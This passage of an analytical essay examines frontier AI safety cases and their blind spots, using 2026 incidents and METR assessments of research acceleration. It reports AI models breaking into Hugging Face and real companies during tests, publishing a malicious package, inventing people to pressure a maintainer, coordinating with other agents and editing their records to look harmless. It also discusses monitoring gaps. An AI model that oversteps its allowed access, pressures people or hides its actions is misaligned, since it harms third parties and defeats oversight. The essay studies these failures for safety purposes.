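| 21 July | OpenAI's own | July, with early signs in late May | 19–20 July | Hugging Face, accounts on four other services, OpenAI's research systems |
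| 30 July | Built for Anthropic by the testing firm Irregular | From April | 24 July | Three organisations |
| 4 August | AISI's own | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub users and an open-source project, with no resulting harm found |
| 4 August | Run by Irregular on OpenAI models | No date given | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | One website |
| 9 September | Built for Anthropic by Irregular | January | August | Unnamed third parties |

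The OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never meant to release. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were.

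OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems ran it over about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

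Anthropic looked for these incidents in 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, led to intrusions.

AISI's case differed because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran a test 122 times on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two, both in a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

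The remaining OpenAI incident resembles the Opus 4.7 one. OpenAI (2026) says that a model attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic about Anthropic's own incidents. Both developers relied on Irregular as a supplier, so their incidents were not independent.

### How thorough was the search?

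Anthropic's review missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, and Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September. The delay for the earliest of the July cases was about three months. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had complained about that shorter delay, saying that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". The January case supports that complaint, because staff found it only while preparing for an outside review.

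Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

This is reassuring about how many transcripts the search covered, but less so about how reliably it recognises an intrusion. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Anthropic also designed the search after learning of all four incidents, so they were not the held-out test that Mowshowitz asked for.

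METR's planned investigation should be better evidence. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. METR had much less access when it reviewed the August misalignment argument. The first term was eight weeks, which METR and Anthropic could extend. AISI also plans a review by METR. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their findings on the OpenAI incident.

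### Were these outcomes on the list?

Of Anthropic's eight pathways, the closest to the incidents it disclosed in July is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers. Anthropic says that no model did so in those incidents. The models reached other people's systems only through their actions. A check for whether a model had copied itself would therefore have missed break-ins at three organisations.

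The harm was far from catastrophic, and a list of routes to catastrophe does not have to include every break-in. But the same route could lead to much more harm. In AISI's case, the malicious code could have reached anyone who used the project if the maintainer had accepted it.

The failure scenarios had overlooked where the intrusions happened, during tests, more than what the models did. If a safety case's scenarios all begin with a model's release, its risk model leaves out harm done during tests. Anthropic's August argument is wider, because it counts harm from misaligned computations wherever they occur, but there was a problem with the safeguards. Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of staff's use of AI agents, but in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) it admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI had likewise concentrated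 its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

An omission like this can greatly raise U, the share of potential harm that safeguards miss, even if tests are a small part of what a model does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards miss 2% of potential harm in ordinary work and all of it in tests. Tests are 1% of the work, but an hour of testing produces ten times as much potential harm as an hour of anything else. Then

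U = (0.01 × 10 × 100% + 0.99 × 1 × 2%) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 11%

An analyst who forgot the tests would put U at 2%. The assumption that tests are more dangerous per hour is reasonable because Anthropic says cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce this behaviour.

Anthropic later checked how its safeguards would have handled the three July incidents. The filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the controls in its coding product would have blocked two. But part of the monitoring system described in the August risk report would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried Anthropic most. This is direct evidence against a low U for that system, although Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

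The assumption that runs are independent also failed. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone on separate tasks, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. In AISI's tests, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used accounts and other material it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A safety case that assesses one model at a time does not account for help from a competitor's model.

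The incidents also suggest a new condition for developers' lists, a task with no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in their test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Each was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a task the models had solved before. AISI reports that mistakes in its instructions sometimes led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, though some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

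### Known behaviour on a new scale

Anthropic attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It had described milder forms of both in the system cards it published with earlier models. For example, Claude Fable 5 had found excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business. Anthropic therefore says the incidents are not a new kind of misalignment.

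That claim is fair about the kind of misalignment, but the August argument counts misalignment as known only at the severity Anthropic expects. Anthropic says these cases were more severe than anything in its system cards, so some of what happened was unknown by the argument's own definition.

The denial also applies only to the four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic supports it by pointing out that no model coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. In AISI's tests, however, Mythos 5 offered to work with other agents and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI called the behaviour new. Anthropic planned to assess those transcripts separately, so its conclusion may not hold once they are included.

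Testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice tasks meant to teach it when to stop and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the practice tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Claim 3 in the August report relies partly on alignment tests, which in this case could not distinguish a better model from a worse one.

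### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to think the systems they found were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

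The research model that stopped by itself was a reason for optimism in July because it was the newest of the three. When the researchers reran it, it kept attacking in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The September explanation changes what Anthropic's total has to include, because the August definitions exclude honest mistakes. If the models had sincerely and reasonably believed they were in a simulation, much of the harm would have been an honest mistake and would not have counted. Under the September explanation it counts, although the stolen credentials and the affected companies are the same. An argument that excludes mistakes therefore depends on judging what a model believed, and Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions.

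In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% may therefore overstate how often they would do so against a real target.

### From "very low" to "low"

The risk report in which Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of the incidents came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The increase was sensible, because behaviour that Anthropic had considered fairly harmless had led to break-ins at real organisations. But Anthropic did not publish the January incident or withdraw its July explanation until almost four weeks after the report.

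The September findings are most relevant to H, the expected harm if misalignment occurs. Claim 2 in the August report rates H as low for known misalignment, but Anthropic now says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences can be. It is hard to tell whether the overall rating should rise again, because "low" has no stated upper limit. Both 2% and 11%, the two values of U in the example above, might count as low.

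The incidents should also reduce confidence in Claim 7, the completeness claim, even though the eight pathways stayed the same. That claim rests mainly on careful thinking about what could go wrong, and similar thinking about safeguards had overlooked third-party tests until a competitor's announcement. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, again in response to an accident.

### Safety arguments that begin before release

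OpenAI has responded by applying stricter requirements during training as well as at release. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its plans for a model called Astra, OpenAI lists unauthorised actions by the model as a pathway to harm, and says this applies to internal development too. It now also requires the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored during all training and testing with tools.

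A safety case for training has to support a different claim, that it is acceptable to continue building and testing the model. There is less evidence for this claim because nobody can test the finished model yet. OpenAI plans to gather evidence of alignment from smaller training runs before starting the large one. This is better than waiting until release, but it assumes the larger model will behave like the smaller ones. Anthropic has warned that abilities and tendencies can change suddenly with scale.

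Testing during development also adds risk of its own. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than r of all runs. This takes about 3/r runs without a failure. If each run also has a probability q of causing an intrusion, then

expected intrusions ≈ 3q/r

If r is one in 10,000 and q is one in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's July review, the developer should expect about 1.3 intrusions while collecting the evidence. The value of q varies enormously between tests. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI (21%), though those runs influenced one another and most of the actions did little damage. A safety case that relies on many tests should therefore include an estimate of q for those tests.

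The developer can't get that estimate from the planned tests before running them, so it needs an argument that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. AISI similarly concluded that containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. A safety case for testing would need to state which models such a judgment covers, so that a more capable model triggers a new review.

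### Eleven months without a classifier

The August risk report also disclosed a failure unrelated to an incomplete list. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not cover traffic from contractors. The Next Web puts that traffic at 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people.

The report examines biological weapons, so the outcome was on the list. The mistake was to assume that the safeguard classifiers were running on the traffic they were supposed to protect. The coffee CCP made the same mistake when it believed that an empty warehouse held Lee's collateral.

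If one exchange in a million had been a dangerous request, there would have been 133 such requests. A classifier that catches 99% would have let through one or two, but with the classifier not running, all 133 would have gone through. Improving the classifier to 99.9% would have made no difference to this traffic, nor would adding another biological weapons scenario to the safety case. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February risk report, which shows how long a false premise can last in an argument that its developer regularly revises.

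Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as those in the August report, but he had not expected Anthropic to choose to disclose them all. This openness makes Anthropic look worse than competitors that publish less, although those competitors' safeguards may have similar gaps.

This kind of false premise is comparatively easy to check. Each day, staff could compare the number of exchanges the company handled with the number the classifiers examined, and investigate any difference. That comparison would not have revealed the intrusions, because the testers had deliberately switched off the filters and the records would have matched the plan.

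## Safety arguments that rest on lists of tasks

Developers relied heavily on inability arguments while AI models were weak. Such an argument depends only on the model failing tasks that the harm would require, so it doesn't rely on safeguards or on the model's goals. It uses two lists, one of routes to the harm and one of tasks that represent those routes.

### From routes to tasks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked the argument out in detail for cyberattacks. Their template, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the institute now called AISI, has four steps:

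1. List the routes to the harm. Each route combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. Choose tasks that stand for each route. For this one, Goemans and colleagues suggest two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them.
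3. Test the model on the tasks. It must score too low to make the non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. Conclude that the model cannot cause the harm.

The developer doesn't have to test every route. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest ones, because a model that cannot help with a basic attack probably cannot help with a sophisticated one. Nuclear engineers reason similarly when they design a plant for the largest credible wave, though cyber testers look for the easiest attacks instead. Both methods depend on ranking the cases reliably. The template ranks attackers by human skill, from novices to well-resourced states, but tasks that are hard for people may be easy for an AI model.

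### Three premises

The reasoning behind the four steps is a chain:

can cause the harm → can follow a listed route → can do that route's tasks → passes the tests

If the model fails the tests, one can reason back step by step to the conclusion that it cannot cause the harm. The reasoning is logically valid, but each step assumes that something is complete, such as the list of failure scenarios or the list of tasks they require.

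A safety argument based on a list of tasks assumes that the list covers every route to harm. In their safety case template, Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, which covers every possibility by definition, but the tests deal only with conventional attacks. The template therefore doesn't argue that the model is unable to carry out novel attacks, the category where unlisted routes are most likely. Instead, the developer watches for novel attacks after release and promises to revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

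**The tasks are necessary.** The argument works only if a model that fails a task can't cause harm by the route that task represents. Separate scores may not capture how abilities combine, and a developer under commercial pressure could choose tasks that its model does badly on.

The template's argument depends on the claim that testing drew out the model's full ability. Testing may underestimate a model because testers give it poor instructions or too few tools, or because the model deliberately underperforms. The template includes a claim that these are all the key reasons for underestimating a model, but leaves it "as an assumption unsupported by evidence". Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

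Testers can also stop too soon. If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts, and can recognise a success, is almost certain to get one.

Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety case. Suppose a developer lists three routes with one task each. It is 90% confident that the list is complete, 95% confident that each task is necessary, and 90% confident that the tests drew out the model's full ability. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 10% + 3 × 5% + 10% = 35%.

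If a premise is false, the argument no longer rules out the harm, though the model may still be unable to cause it. Even if the chance of a false premise is only 1%, the argument alone cannot show that the risk is below 1%. The target in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues was one in ten million per year.

### Cyber capability since 2024

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues wrote that no release of a language model had led to novel cyberattacks. By 2026, according to The Decoder, the security company Palo Alto Networks described the latest models as "a step-change in capability". The company said that three weeks of analysis by AI models had matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into systems with the owner's permission. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it benefits from alarm about attackers. But OpenAI's models did break into Hugging Face during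 a test, and they had previously solved most of that test's tasks.

A developer can no longer use an inability argument for models like these, at least for ordinary attacks. It has to argue that safeguards prevent the harm, which Goemans and colleagues classify as a *control* argument.

The intrusions of 2026 also exposed a gap in the template's list of routes. Every route begins with a human attacker, but nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. Goemans and colleagues had called autonomous AI capabilities speculative and left them to future research. A safety case that followed their template could have described every listed attacker correctly and still have missed the break-in. A developer could easily add a route with no human attacker, but would then need a different pass mark, because the template's is based on how much the AI model improves a person's performance.

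### Routes that skip a task

A new capability can make a task unnecessary for causing harm without changing the model's score on that task. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find one serious flaw in a program, and the model fails. Its successor also fails, but has learned to combine several minor flaws that together do as much damage. Only the first model's failure is evidence of safety. Palo Alto Networks reported that models sometimes combined flaws that were individually rated low.

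The agent in AISI's tests that invented people to pressure a maintainer relied on persuasion, which neither set of exercises in the template's main example covers. A developer could list persuasion as a separate route, since the template mentions deceptive emails as a method of attack, but someone has to think of each such route before it can be listed.

Experts usually choose tasks by asking how a person would carry out the attack. An AI model might instead use a strategy with no human counterpart. The list of tasks could then be wrong even if the experts understood perfectly what human attackers need. Running the same tests on every new model would not correct the list, because the tests cover only the tasks already on it.

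### Research can speed up before AI automates it

Anthropic's argument about automated research had a similar flaw. AI models could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power within and between countries. If the models also had dangerous goals, they could cause catastrophes themselves. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" and wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "far from being able to fully automate" the work that research in key fields requires. The report has five pages on this risk and 45 on sabotage.

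Full automation is not necessary for the harm that Anthropic described, which is rapid acceleration. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and does not affect the rest, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 60% and s at 6, the speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 2. Research moves twice as fast, although people still do 40% of the original work unaided. The formula also partly supports Anthropic's argument, because a tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI takes over at least 90% of the work. How reassuring the February argument is therefore depends on how large a speed-up would be dangerous.

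In its May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. It also thought that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

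If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence against full automation, which would be hard to miss, but weaker evidence against a large speed-up inside one company. METR also considered Anthropic's planned changes to the report, but in its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

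### When models pass the tests

A test is *saturated* when models complete nearly all its tasks. In February Anthropic hoped to develop new ways to assess research ability as its existing ones saturated. Around that time, LessWrong forum user wunan quoted a complaint that all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation and provided little evidence against a dramatic acceleration. By August the best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic now rated the risk "low" instead of "very low", with less confidence.

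A model that fails a task necessary for a harm cannot cause that harm. This inability argument no longer works once a model saturates the test, but the model may still lack something else the harm requires. A saturated test also cannot distinguish a model that barely passes from one that is far more capable, because no score can exceed 100%. The option formula that could not represent negative oil prices had a similar limit.

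Harder tests may not last long either. METR measures tasks by how long they take people. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a test whose longest tasks are eight times as long as those that models can now complete would saturate in about a year.

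As task-based tests became less useful, evaluators turned to information from the companies. In September METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Information from the company may be better evidence than a saturated test, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

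### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the risk report gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it hid how close the company was to a factor of two.

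From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers, and they reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment's main benchmark measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The table compares METR's estimates, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), with two measures of individual productivity. The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and Brinsa reports the staff poll.

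| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
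| The same comparison with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The two productivity figures are much higher than the others, but both are weak evidence. Anthropic says its code figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, and staff answered the poll with emoji in a chat channel. Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, the formula above would give an overall speed-up of only about two if AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

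Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The benchmarks behind the main estimate are becoming saturated.

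If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised the rate by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The factor would be 1.24 with METR's lower figure and 2.6 with its higher one. These estimates may be too low, because researchers were already getting some help from AI during the earlier period. The evidence is therefore not enough to determine whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research.

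### A warning threshold that nobody can read

Between its February and August reports, Anthropic updated its threshold for automated research, which is meant to give early warning. In November METR found it "plausible" that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed this threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

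The risk can still be low when a threshold is crossed, because an early warning should come before the danger. But METR published its view almost four months after the date it was assessing, and Anthropic had developed newer models by then. When the price of oil jumped past CME's warning band, everyone could see the settlement price. Anthropic and its reviewers have to estimate the quantity that triggers the warning, and their range includes values above and below two. This uncertainty will delay the response if Anthropic acts only once someone proves that its models have crossed the threshold, but will bring it forward if Anthropic acts unless someone can show that they have not.

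People outside the company have even less evidence. Mowshowitz points out that, judging by the released models alone, there could have been a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. He thinks that explanation is untenable once recent internal models are included. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks are especially important because they correspond to 1 − f in the formula, the part of the work that AI does not speed up. The size of that part determines whether the acceleration will soon level off or research could become much faster still.

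Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers accelerate. This is a serious concern, since publishing them might increase the danger METR was trying to measure, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping them from competitors. METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and criticising redactions could cost METR future access. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of the investigation. He thinks Congress should ask to see the full report.

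### Harder tasks and the same missing step

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

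A developer could base a new inability argument on these failures, claiming that AI cannot automate research because it lacks judgment. The failures would be good evidence against full automation in the near future. But using them to rule out a large acceleration would repeat the February mistake, because people can supply the judgment while AI does the rest. The existence of a task that models fail is also weak evidence of safety, because evaluators look for harder tasks once models have passed the old ones, so there will probably be such a task for some time.

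The failed tasks would be more useful if the developer measured what share of the work they represent. If AI cannot help with half of the work, research can at most double in speed, however good AI becomes at the other half. If it cannot help with a tenth, research can become at most ten times faster.

Even this limit depends on researchers continuing to work in the same way. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI assistance, they try far more ideas. Choosing the right experiment matters less when a team can run many, so faster coding can partly replace the judgment that the models lack. Some experiments still have to wait for a training run, which faster coding does not shorten.

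## Dealing with outcomes that nobody listed

A developer that doubts that its list of failure scenarios is complete can search for missing ones, estimate how much risk they add, or rely on protection that works whatever the cause of failure. AI developers have put the most effort into searching, but they seldom search systematically.

### Searching a diagram of the controls

Developers' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but no structured method for finding hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) tests system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence. Analysts ask how the people, teams and programs that control a system could give it a harmful instruction or fail to give a necessary one, even when everything works as designed.

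Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The danger was that the agent would leak the company's code. The method has four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the conditions (*hazards*) that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information they get back.
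3. For each instruction in the diagram, ask whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why each of these unsafe actions might happen.

The safety team might not tell the agent to shut down during a leak, might shut it down when there is no leak, might do so too late, or might keep it switched off for longer than necessary. Mylius examined why a shutdown might come too late and found causes that were not technical. The team might wait because the company wants to finish an important project, and security staff might lack the authority to overrule research managers. He also considered a command to reset the agent's memory, which could fail because of a software bug while nobody checks whether it worked.

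The sketch had not dealt with these causes, but its authors never meant it to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was a fairly easy test. Mylius did not run a workshop on the same system, so his results can't show that STPA finds more than a group of experts would. He suggests a pilot study to compare the two. He also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that would probably have shown how to prevent at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the incidents had already happened, and the result would be weaker evidence if the engineers knew about them.

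STPA's clearest advantage over a workshop is that analysts can see which questions they have not yet answered. At the third stage they ask four questions about each instruction in the diagram, so 24 instructions give 96 questions. But the questions cover only what is in the diagram. Mylius left out everything before deployment, and all six of his losses fall on the AI company. These limits are reasonable for a demonstration, and he notes that a full analysis might include losses to others. In a real safety case, the same limits would have excluded the intrusions of 2026, which happened during tests and harmed other organisations. If Anthropic's analysts had put the testing firm Irregular in such a diagram, they would have had to ask who could stop its tests and how that person would know when to stop them.

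### Red teaming without a target

In *red teaming*, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually with a particular danger in mind. Open-ended red teamers look for any kind of harm and report whatever they manage to produce, so they can find behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

Few developers commit to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored between 0 and 10% on the search for unknown risks. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia indicated that it might test for "emerging risks". None described a process for discovering new categories of risk. All twelve also scored 10% or less on using what red teams find to update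 their models of risk.

The median score across all criteria was 18%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, but this would hardly help with unknown risks, because no competitor has a good practice for them.

These scores measure written commitments, and developers may do more than they promise. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, for example, but Stelling and colleagues gave credit only for commitments in the frameworks. They also assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

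Legislation now gives these documents more weight. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Code's sources of risk include a model's capabilities, its tendencies, what it has access to, and the context in which people use it. The paper finds that many companies' own frameworks concentrate on capabilities and tendencies, and deal less systematically with access and context. The Code's wider view would have been useful at AISI, where the models could affect real projects partly because AISI had given them internet access. But somebody still has to think of the risks that each source could create.

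California can fine a large developer up to $1m each time the developer violates its own framework. The fines give the promises in the framework some force, but they may also discourage precise promises, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague one, such as a promise to consider emerging risks where appropriate.

### Searching the argument for defeaters

Reviewers can also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a fictional company wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. It raises three challenges to a claim about taking the agent down if something goes wrong: staff need time to respond after they detect a problem, the agent's capabilities may grow while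 the claim is supposed to hold, and some of the code it wrote may already be in shipped products.

Each of these challenges gives someone a fact to check, unlike the general defeater "something else could happen". The last one also exposes a harm that the company cannot undo by switching the agent off.

Barrett and colleagues want the person who approves a system to record what they do not understand about it, and any unease they cannot explain, as a prompt to look for further defeaters. Unexplained unease is weak evidence of danger, but it takes little effort to record and may point to a problem that fits none of the existing categories. The researchers tried the method by acting out the roles, but have not yet tested whether it can distinguish decision-makers who understand the system from those who don't.

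A team that refutes every defeater it has found still has to claim that it found all the important ones. A list of failure scenarios depends on the same claim of completeness, although the search for defeaters may catch things that the search for scenarios missed.

### Working backwards from a failed argument

AI developers could also apply the CCPs' reverse stress test to their estimates of risk, starting from a failure and looking for its causes.

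Suppose safeguards miss 2% of potential harm wherever monitoring is running, and all of it everywhere else. If z is the share of potential harm that arises outside monitoring, the share that safeguards miss overall is

U = z + 0.02 × (1 − z)

Suppose also that the safety case fails if U exceeds 10%. That happens when z exceeds 0.08/0.98, or about 8%. Staff would then look for unmonitored activities that could together account for 8% of the potential harm, without having to guess what a model might do in them. In early 2026, this search could have led OpenAI and Anthropic to the tests that their monitoring did not cover.

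Ziosi and colleagues describe a related method, the fishbone diagram, in which analysts trace a bad outcome back to its possible causes. Other researchers recommend it for AI when uncertainty is high, but not for dangers that come from complicated interactions, such as competition between developers. Working backwards also finds only the causes of the failure that analysts start from. If Anthropic's staff started from the total in its August risk report, they would miss honest mistakes, because that total excludes them.

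### How often will the next incident be new?

However good the search, a developer still needs to know how much it has missed. Past surprises can help here. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which bears the names of the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next report is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

The chance that the next incident report is of a new type is about N₁/N, where N is the number of reports so far and N₁ is the number of types reported only once. If a developer has 200 reports and 12 types appear only once, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%.

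To see why, imagine taking one report at random out of the file and checking whether the other 199 include another of its type. For 12 of the 200 reports they don't, and each of those 12 would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest. The count in Kaplan and Garrick's category "other" returns to zero whenever analysts add the latest surprise to their list. The Good–Turing estimate avoids this problem because a type that has appeared once still counts as a sign that more are missing.

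The estimate could also help a developer decide when to stop red teaming. If 50 of the last 200 findings are the only ones of their type, the next finding has about a 25% chance of being a new type, and the search is far from finished.

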